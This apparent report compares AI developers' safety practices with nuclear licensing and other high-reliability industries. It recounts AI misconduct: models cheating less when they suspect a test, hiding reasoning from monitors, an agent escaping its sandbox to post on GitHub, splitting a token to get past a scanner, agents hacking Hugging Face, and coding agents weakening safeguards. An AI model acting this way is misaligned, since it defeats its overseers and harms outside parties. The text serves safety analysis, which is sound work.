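Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tells its models that they may point out a likely test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how well this has worked. Anthropic audited transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of them, awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But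 cheema complains that Anthropic reported little about how the choices changed, or by how much. The direction matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or, like Mythos 5 in the July incident, may attack real people because it has decided they aren't real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, measured the effect directly in one case. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognized could understate its cheating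 by a factor of about five.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a model completes 10,000 tests without a failure but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion always made it behave well, only the other 400 runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real work. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 3 in 400, or 7,500 in a million instead of 300. This is a worst case, since many models that suspect a test probably behave as they would have anyway, but a developer can't rule it out without estimating how much suspicion changes behavior.

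Testers also can't identify the runs in which the model suspected nothing just by reading its reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes, according to ifeng. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A transcript that never mentions testing is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect a test.

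AISI had warned in May that oversight would probably get harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's work is a good example of preparing for a failure before it happens, because AISI identified what might go wrong and then kept measuring it.

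Even specialists studying the same incident can disagree about how to interpret a model's good behavior. In tests after the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, and newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the difference is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

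Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer that followed this advice would give a failed test much more weight than a passed one, and would not accept "it thought it was a game" as a reason to stop investigating.

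### Do imagined disasters distract from real ones?

Kroll and colleagues would object to some of this preparation. They reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself, or about hypothetical future inventions, especially when these draw attention away from how harm arises in particular systems already in use. One of their examples is a US healthcare model that used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this problem even though they were explicitly worried about bias.

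Kroll and colleagues also argue that major disasters are seldom as unforeseeable as they look. Before *Challenger* and Chernobyl, they write, the hazards were well known, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. On this view, a company should spend less time inventing scenarios and more time listening to its staff. OpenAI's experience before July supports this view, since several people had already seen the agents misbehaving.

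Safety engineers have always had to think about accidents that haven't happened. In systems safety, the discipline that Kroll and colleagues draw on, engineers define the losses to avoid and then look for conditions that could lead to them. Attention and money are limited, and a terrible enough scenario can seem to justify any amount of either, but a company that defined only losses it had already suffered would be unprepared for its first large accident.

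Many preparations are also useful whoever is right about the worst case. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which they say has largely seen the 2026 incidents as a crisis for alignment. A working shutdown control would help on either view. The disagreement matters more for expensive work on dangers that no current model has shown. For that work, a developer could reasonably ask for some observed behavior that might lead to the imagined disaster.

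Nuclear power offers some support for both sides, because imagining an accident pointed to roughly the right danger but the industry did not act on it. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which estimated the risk of meltdowns before any large American power reactor had suffered one. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, coolant leaked through a stuck-open valve, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

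## Is releasing models step by step compatible with nuclear safety norms?

A company with no accidents to study can also learn by releasing a limited version of its product and watching what goes wrong. OpenAI does this through iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models and learning from how people use each one before releasing the next. Reactors also reach full power in steps, so nuclear regulators need not reject the whole approach, though they would still disagree with part of it.

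### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI began releasing models in stages in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

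OpenAI later decided that its fears about GPT-2 had been out of proportion. The blogger thezvi quotes its explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to arrive in a single leap, so it treated weak systems with a caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and society has time to adjust.

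OpenAI defended the policy again in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), this time using the example of a model it had not released. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. When staff started using it, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

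The argument has four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss some of what models do in real use.
2. Early errors are small, because the early steps are small.
3. People and institutions adapt to each model before a much stronger one arrives.
4. The developer learns the lessons of one model in time to apply them to the next.

There is good evidence that laboratory tests miss things. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, so people designing tests around those models had little reason to check what a model would do after an hour of trying to get out.

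It is harder to say whether society adapts. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, people have recognized since the 1970s that innovation creates a tension between knowing enough about a technology's risks to choose a response and having enough control to carry it out. An early release helps people learn about the risks, but it also creates customers and investors who may later resist restrictions.

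Nuclear practice avoids relying on the other two premises, that early errors will be small and that lessons will arrive in time.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), a paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini based on the Berkeley studies, describes organizations that aim for trial without error, which means learning to run a system without relying on failures that would be intolerable. Most organizations improve by making mistakes and correcting them, as many theorists of decision-making recommend, but air traffic controllers can't find the minimum safe distance between aircraft by shrinking it until two collide. The organizations in the Berkeley studies still learn constantly from small faults, drills and near misses.

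The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used the same phrase as a criticism. His letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), is dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. In it, he denied that the accident had refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

Wildavsky developed this into a theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things, make mistakes and recover. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, gives Wildavsky's three reasons for usually preferring resilience. Nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do. The same technology usually brings both safety and harm, so banning it also gives up the safety. And a whole system stays stable only if its parts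 take risks, some of which go badly. Wildavsky therefore wanted policymakers to ask whether a technology does more good than harm, not whether it does any harm.

He made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to handle, for which he thought anticipation worked better. AI developers often can't do either. This gives OpenAI an argument for releasing models step by step that is at least as good as the one it makes itself, because an authority that doesn't know what to forbid may well forbid the wrong things.

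But Wildavsky's advice was to "sample the unknown in small doses". A hundred chemists testing different compounds take separate risks, whereas a hundred million people using one AI model are all exposed to the same faults, so releasing a popular model is not a small dose. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society without asking who gets which. A net benefit to society may not console people harmed by someone else's experiment. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's hacking tests.

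In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe four situations in which trial and error fails. A trial may affect so many people that even one error is a catastrophe. The harm may be irreversible. Evidence of it may come too late, as with the pesticide DDT, whose harmful effects took about 25 years to establish. Or there may be too many hazards to monitor. Morone and Woodhouse's example is the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

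They had expected to find that American regulators had done a poor job, but found a "surprisingly intelligent process" in the five areas they studied. Regulators often limited the possible damage first, assumed the worst where they were uncertain, and ran tests instead of waiting to learn from experience. In genetic engineering, for example, scientists agreed in the 1970s to strict containment rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and relaxed them as the evidence improved. By 1988 they had run thousands of experiments without any known health problems. The scientists learned by doing, but they started under rules that would probably have kept a mistake inside the laboratory.

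### How a reactor reaches full power

According to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a nuclear operator must obtain authorization at the end of each stage of a plant's life. The stages usually include site and design review, construction, commissioning and operation, and decommissioning. In the UK, the operator must present a safety case arguing, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a specific use under defined conditions. In the US, the operator submits a safety analysis report for a similar purpose.

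Operators have to consider accidents as well as normal running, and use defence in depth to keep a small fault from getting worse. Guerra and Khlaaf stress that regulators want documents from operators because writing them is supposed to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand it and can control it.

Once a plant is running, its staff work within written operating limits. In the United States these are the technical specifications, which are part of the license. They include the maximum reactor pressure, which safety equipment must be working, and what staff must do if it isn't. If one emergency diesel generator breaks down, for example, the specifications typically allow 72 hours to repair it, though some plants have longer. If staff miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down, and they don't have to persuade anyone that the broken generator matters.

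Staff bring a new reactor to full power in stages. They load the fuel, begin a controlled chain reaction and run tests at no more than about 5% power. They then raise the power, often to around 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and compare the reactor's behavior at each level with their predictions. Each level is a hold point, where work stops until a designated person or committee accepts the results. The regulator makes some of these decisions itself, especially whether to allow fuel loading. The plant's own reviewers make many of the others, under a test program that the regulator has examined. At Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, the NRC allowed the operator to load fuel in August 2022. The chain reaction began the following March, and commercial operation began in July.

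Nuclear operators therefore also learn by running the reactor. They differ from AI developers in what they must show before each step and in who can refuse permission. An operator must state in advance how the reactor should behave at 50% power, and a surprising result is a reason to stop even if it did no damage. AI developers can rarely make predictions that exact. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

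OpenAI's September guidelines for frontier training borrow a good deal from nuclear licensing. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team makes its safety argument, another staff member writes a dissent report to look for flaws in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

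| | New nuclear reactor | OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before starting | Safety case or safety analysis report | Safety argument covering alignment, containment and monitoring |
| Who challenges it | The regulator's specialists | A colleague, through the dissent report |
| Who can refuse | The regulator, or plant reviewers for smaller steps | The head or a vice president of research, the head of safety, or the chief scientist |
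| When work must stop | When staff can't meet a written operating limit | When nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |

An individual veto is much stronger than a vote, since one worried reviewer can block the run. But two of the three kinds of reviewer lead research, and all of them work for OpenAI. The board's safety committee can read the safety argument, and auditors get enough access to check it, but no regulator has to approve the run.

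OpenAI has also used something close to a hold point. It said its largest planned run would wait while smaller runs produced "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is the same idea as testing a reactor at 5% power before going further. But OpenAI didn't say what result would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't check whether the smaller runs had passed.

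OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

*Book Review*, a LessWrong post about the history *Safe Enough?*, describes the early nuclear industry as one that "tried to move fast and break things". In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, when no commercial reactor operating in the United States produced 300. Engineers had to extrapolate from much smaller reactors, and more orders followed before anyone had operated the large ones. An AI developer that starts training a model before it understands the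 last one is in a similar position.

### When learning by release is defensible

The four weaknesses that Morone and Woodhouse identified suggest four conditions for learning by release. Errors have to be bounded, detectable and reversible, and feedback has to arrive faster than the danger grows. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose a flaw causes *r* failures a day, each doing an average amount of harm *s*. The developer takes *t* days to notice the flaw and another *u* days to stop it. The total harm is

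*H* = *r* × *s* × (*t* + *u*)

Releasing a model to learn from it is defensible if the largest plausible *H* would be tolerable, including to people who never chose to use the model. A small first release keeps *r* down, and limits on what the model can do keep *s* down. Monitoring shortens *t*, and the ability to withdraw the model shortens *u*.

The formula assumes that *r* and *s* stay constant. If the number of failures doubles every 12 hours, a five-day delay multiplies the daily number by 2^10, or about 1,000. Failures can also grow more slowly, if a stronger model with the same flaw replaces the first one before anyone understands the problem. Stopping a flaw doesn't undo the harm already done, so *s* has to be small when the harm is permanent.

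A chatbot flaw usually meets these conditions. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after releasing it. If such a flaw seriously affected 1 in 10,000 of 100 million daily conversations, there would be 40,000 bad ones in four days. Most of these would do little harm, and OpenAI would learn something its tests had missed. But a few of those users might be in a crisis and act on what the chatbot told them. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would cut the number of bad conversations to 400.

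A model with downloadable weights is a much harder case. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take them back, so *u* has no upper limit. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way and could not have recalled even the smallest version. The staged release was safe only because the early versions couldn't do much damage. Developers of such models are in much the same position as the policymakers Short described in 1990. Short thought biotechnology had already spread so far that they could do little except demand responsible behavior and cope with any dangers.

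A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, learn from that, and release the weights months later. This would help, but people who download a model can train its safeguards away, so experience with the hosted version may make the downloadable one look safer than it is. A safety case should therefore cover each kind of release separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats publishing the weights, offering hosted access and using a model internally as different kinds of deployment.

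An agent can affect people outside the company even in internal use, which should be the easiest case because the developer can watch the agent and switch it off. This happened when OpenAI tested a long-running model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it.

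Nobody was hurt, because the contestants had only gained a useful technique. But OpenAI couldn't take the technique back, and it couldn't have taken back a leaked password either. A developer can switch off the agent and still be unable to reverse what it has done.

The agent's workarounds could also be hard to detect. When a scanner blocked it from using an access token, a kind of digital key, the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so that the scanner never processed the whole token. It told the user what it was doing and why, so a person reading along would have caught the workaround, but software checking one action at a time did not.

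OpenAI tested its new safeguards by rerunning the model in a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop in its computing environment, but the command timed out. OpenAI may well be right that this was minor, since the damage would have stayed within that environment, but nobody had designed the time-out as a safeguard.

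In this episode, OpenAI also learned the right lesson from iterative deployment, but evidently not everyone who needed the lesson learned it in time. When OpenAI published its account on July 20, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, so the company knew by about the start of July that a persistent model might spend an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. That month it still ran its hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the agents broke into Hugging Face.

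### Why a check before release comes too late

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, gave a broader warning about internal safeguards at a briefing in late September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan said this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He also thought that the evaluations developers publish might not represent how they use their models.

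OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed part of this. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in its July tests. Gioino notes that the Claude models that broke into outside systems lacked the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic applies to its public models.

A review before release can't prevent an attack that agents carry out during testing. OpenAI acknowledged in August that building and testing models internally gets riskier as the models become more capable. Nuclear regulators require operators to get permission before loading fuel, which is when the hazard begins, rather than just before the plant sells electricity. The equivalent moment for AI is when a developer first gives a capable model tools and a lot of computing power, which may happen during training.

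This will matter more if AI speeds up AI research, as Chan, Manning and their co-authors warned in a paper published the day before the briefing. A company might then train several generations of models for its own use before releasing any of them. Customers couldn't find flaws in those models, so nearly all the feedback would have to come from inside the company.

Developers could use something like a reactor's technical specifications to govern internal runs. For a test with thousands of agents, the limits might include:

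- Monitors must read every agent's actions and reasoning.
- Somebody must have checked that day that the test environment has no route to the internet.
- Staff must have stopped a real run successfully within the past month.
- The number of agents, and the systems they can reach, must stay within what the safety argument assumed.

Each limit would need its own deadline. If the monitors failed, for instance, staff might have 30 minutes to restore them before the run had to stop. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have started its July tests with the monitoring off. Testers would still need to disable some safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, but the specifications could require stronger isolation and fewer agents when they do. OpenAI's rule that a run pauses when nobody acknowledges a priority alert is already a limit of this kind.

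### What withholding a model costs

Holding a model back can do harm too, as Wildavsky would have pointed out. The *Safe Enough?* review opens with a remark by David Okrent, a former member of the US government's reactor safety advisory committee, that people who don't pursue safety cost-effectively are "killing people". A reactor that never opens can't melt down, but a coal plant may run in its place and pollute the air. Similarly, a delayed AI model might have helped find a drug or fix a dangerous software flaw.

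The case is strongest in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to have advanced models during this period so they can find and fix weaknesses before powerful hacking tools become widely available. The company sells such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

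Hugging Face's experience supports it anyway. An earlier Fortune story, which Gioino links to, reported that the company used a Chinese open-source model to fight off the attack in July after the guardrails on American models got in its way. The model Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents was therefore of the kind that is hardest to justify releasing under the four conditions.

This is a good argument for getting capable models to defenders quickly, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. A developer could start by giving a few hundred vetted security teams access to a model on the developer's servers, where it can log their use and cut off anyone who misuses the model. It could widen access after a set period if the logs met a standard it had already published, and consider releasing the weights as the final step. Attackers would also get stronger tools in the meantime, perhaps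 from a less careful developer, so each hold point would need a time limit that the developer exceeds only for a good reason.

The drawbacks of withholding a model have little bearing on safeguards for internal use. Monitoring a test run uses computing power and may delay some research, but it doesn't take a working model away from any defender.

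## Do high-reliability methods fit organizations that do research at speed?

Operating limits and hold points work best when the equipment stays the same long enough for people to learn it. An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, but this week's landings are much like last week's, and engineers know why the arresting cables hold. An AI developer replaces its main product every few months and can't fully explain how the current one works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described modern AI as "grown more than designed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

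Routines prevent particular mistakes, and they also remind people what can go wrong. A mechanic who checks a toolbox four times a day is reminded each time that a loose wrench can destroy an engine. Researchers whose work changes every week have few reminders like that.

### Why the culture is hard to build

David Manheim argued in 2023 that other safety measures depend on culture, and he also explained why AI companies would struggle to build a safety culture. It usually requires agreement about the risks, and people in AI don't agree. People also take a danger more seriously when they live with it or suffer from failures themselves. Pilots are aboard the aircraft they fly, but an AI researcher's mistake is more likely to hurt somebody else, perhaps years later. Other industries use checklists and exercises to keep people alert to the hazards they face now, but Manheim thought most AI risks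 weren't suited to this approach.

AI companies also started with unhelpful habits. In Manheim's account, academic researchers rarely consider the dangers of their own work and like to share it openly, while startups want to move fast and break things. Hiring could slowly change these habits, but he said companies weren't recruiting people who cared about safety culture. Managers can't make up for that if most of their staff don't care about safety.

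His point about routines is now the most dated, because agents leave their test environments often enough that staff can practice stopping them, as in a fire drill. Recruitment may be changing too, at least at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company's tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. It calls the tally a rough proxy, and people who are good at alignment research may still be careless about security.

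Manheim's remedy was to turn the methods he recommended for anticipating risks, such as red-teaming, into habits. For example, a company could attack every new model on a fixed schedule, so that the exercise became routine even though the attacks differed each time. He also thought audits could make it widely known when a company didn't care about safety.

### How long it takes, and what staff will put up with

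Raymond Arnold based his eight-year estimate for changing an organization's culture on Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa. Hospitals get clear feedback, and their staff don't want to kill patients. Arnold considered AI harder on both counts, because its failures are less clear and could be much worse. If a developer had begun changing its culture in 2023, when Arnold wrote, and took as long as Genesis did, it would finish in 2031. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher before then, by March 2028.

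Arnold wanted this change to be among a company's top three priorities. One reader replied that an organization can have only one top priority, and that anything ranked second gives way so often that it hardly counts. Arnold partly agreed, saying that a small group of leaders can pursue several priorities but can communicate only one to their employees. When OpenAI executives answered a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to move quickly, they were communicating that speed was their top priority.

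Another commenter, drawing on conversations with people who know biological safety, warned that some of its rules are stricter than the work requires, such as washing your hands for a full 15 minutes after getting something on them. Laboratory staff have a fair idea of how dangerous their materials are, so they conclude that the rules are there to protect the institution and begin to ignore them. The commenter suggested separating the rules that definitely matter from the rest. Some people would welcome burdensome rules for AI because they want it to develop more slowly, but the commenter thought this could work only if regulators imposed the rules. Inside a company, a three-page form for a ten-minute experiment on a tiny model would mostly teach researchers to fill in forms without thinking.

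### How fast the work now moves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the average number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown a lot. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

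These figures measure how long agents run, not what they achieve. Kahn's article converts the August figure into three days of "research output", but an agent can run for a day without making progress. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks without human intervention when the task would take a person two to four hours, and 35% when it would take four to eight.

The best outside evidence on whether this activity speeds up progress concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

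Even if progress has sped up less than the agents' hours suggest, someone has to supervise their work. At 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, a researcher's agents together run for about 46 hours. A researcher who spent one hour a day checking on them would have about 80 seconds for each hour of agent activity.

Agents also replace some of the conversations that let colleagues know what is going on. OpenAI teams that held office hours to help with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who misses the small favors people used to ask of each other, because each one created "a little mutual awareness." Carrier crews rely on constant talk to notice trouble, and an AI company that loses this talk may need to replace it with shift handovers or a short daily meeting between teams.

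### Deferring to an agent

The principle of deference to expertise is awkward to apply when an AI agent has done the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. One employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Claude may understand a given piece of code better than any employee does, so taken literally, the principle would let Claude decide what to do about a fault.

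Deferring to AI agents as the experts on code would be unwise with current models, because their accounts of their own work aren't reliable enough, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes also mentions an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. An engineer who deferred to those agents about that code would have approved the change.

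The Navy's rule for deck crews suggests a better arrangement, because it let sailors stop flights but not order them. An agent could have the authority to halt its own work and call a person, but not to restart that work, extend its permissions or interfere with its monitoring. If it stopped without good reason, the company would lose some computing time.

Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval is a weak check unless the engineer can explain what the repair does. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has Claude review every proposed change. It found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.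 The review is a useful extra check, but the reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

Human experts see very little of what agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, to people, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Reading those transcripts teaches people what misbehaving agents look like, so the company would do well to rotate its researchers through the job.

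### Laboratories that handle hazards

Biologists who study dangerous germs and physicists who work with plutonium have combined research with reliability for decades, with uneven results. Some people argue that the two are incompatible, because research means trying things nobody has tried before.

One reader of Arnold's post described a high-containment laboratory where the reader's wife had worked on the virus that causes COVID-19. Staff needed about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam before they could enter, but some still put off changing a filter or battery when their protective suit signaled that it was due, and some worked through the night to finish an experiment. The reader thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened. This story is secondhand and covers only one laboratory, but a former laboratory worker also told Arnold that managers generally argue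 for the lowest safety category they can get. AI developers face the same temptation when they decide which capability level a new model has reached.

A better-documented failure occurred in June 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Scientists in a high-containment laboratory were testing a new way to prepare anthrax samples for analysis. They checked for surviving bacteria after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the samples to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the original plates. Dozens of employees might have inhaled anthrax, though none fell ill.

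Biologists routinely change their experiments without an accident like this, because the cabinets, airflow and waste procedures stay the same whatever they are studying. But in 2014 the scientists had changed the step meant to make the samples safe, and hadn't properly tested the new version.

### The Los Alamos stand-down

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico maintains US nuclear weapons. On July 16, 2004, its director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except activities designated as critical. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, he did so because a laser had partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing the required eye protection, and two computer disks of classified data seemed to be missing. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened.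 Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the stand-down.

Managers and government officials then sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. They rated 341 as low risk, including office work and unclassified computing, and almost all of these resumed within about a month. They rated another 25 as moderately hazardous. The remaining 18 involved items such as nuclear materials or classified disks, and most restarted between October and the following February. Before hazardous work could resume, its staff had to assess their own operation, a separate board had to review the assessment, and both the director and the government's site manager had to approve. These assessments found 430 problems that needed fixing before work restarted and 3,047 that could wait.

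The laboratory put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, and its government overseers estimated that it could be as high as $370 million. GAO trusted neither figure, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the stand-down. Not all of the scientists' time was lost, since those who couldn't do hazardous experiments had often written papers or caught up on other work.

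The missing disks turned out never to have existed. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory, and the laboratory fired them, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. Nanos had acted partly on a false alarm, though falsifying an inventory is a serious lapse. The site manager thought the stand-down was appropriate. By the end of September 2005, almost all the important programs had caught up, although some had less time to analyze test results.

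The stand-down did less to change attitudes. GAO described a long-standing view at the laboratory that safety precautions were "too cumbersome" and not really necessary. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) recounts that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. The site manager said Los Alamos had a less rigorous safety culture than other Energy Department facilities. Some of those facilities also do hazardous research, so research alone can't explain the difference.

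OpenAI's researchers also switched to other models when the company restricted their work. After August 7, OpenAI allowed its Astra model to run only in more secure environments, and the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. By those figures, total computing in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by only about 2%. Arnold had worried that researchers with nothing to do during a pause might carry on making AI more capable without much supervision. Switching models is harmless and makes a pause much less disruptive if the danger is specific to one model, but the pause achieves less than it seems to if the danger lies in how the company runs all its agents.

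### Operations and research

Los Alamos sorted its activities by risk after it had stopped nearly all of them. An AI developer could sort its activities in advance, because much of its work is closer to routine operation, like running a power plant, than to invention.

| Part of the company | Practices that suit it | Where the fit is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters and internal networks | Daily checks for routes to the internet, a second person to approve new permissions, surprise shutdown drills | Agents may find a route that isn't on the checklist |
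| Long training runs | Shift handovers, written limits, an engineer who can pause the run, independent approval to restart | A new model may do something nobody set a limit for |
| Live services | Staged releases, rollback practice, reviews after outages | Millions of users find faults that staff never rehearsed |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Fixed rules for isolation and monitoring, with review of any change to them | The tests themselves have to change often |
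| Open-ended research, such as theory and experiments on small models | Independent attempts to reproduce results, reviewers with different training | Drills and approvals would mostly waste time |

Tests of dangerous abilities are the easiest to misclassify. Because they answer a research question, people may give them the freedom that research usually gets, but the hazard comes from thousands of agents with tools. Researchers should be free to invent new tests while treating the sandbox and monitors as biologists treat their biosafety cabinets. Leaving the monitoring off, as OpenAI did in July, changes the containment, as the new method of preparing anthrax did.

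A model can also move from one row to another. An experiment that is harmless with a small model may belong with the dangerous tests with a stronger one, so a developer would have to sort its experiments again for each new model. OpenAI did something like this when it moved Astra to more secure environments.

One reply to Arnold recommended companies that design computer chips and self-driving cars, instead of the carrier, as the example for training and releasing new models. These companies also make new things, and a serious bug can cost billions of dollars. They often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find as many important bugs as possible. A company may at first limit a self-driving car to certain areas, weather and hours, then extend those limits as the evidence improves. An AI developer could copy most of this. But a verification team can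 check a chip against a specification of what it should do, and nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose model.

Another reply described the quality engineers in heavily regulated factories, who check every change, however small, against the rules and can veto it. Nobody could do this for all the code at a company where agents write most of it, but it seems feasible for the much smaller amount that controls isolation, monitoring and shutdown. Checking changes there would also have given a person the best chance of catching the two agents that weakened OpenAI's safeguards.

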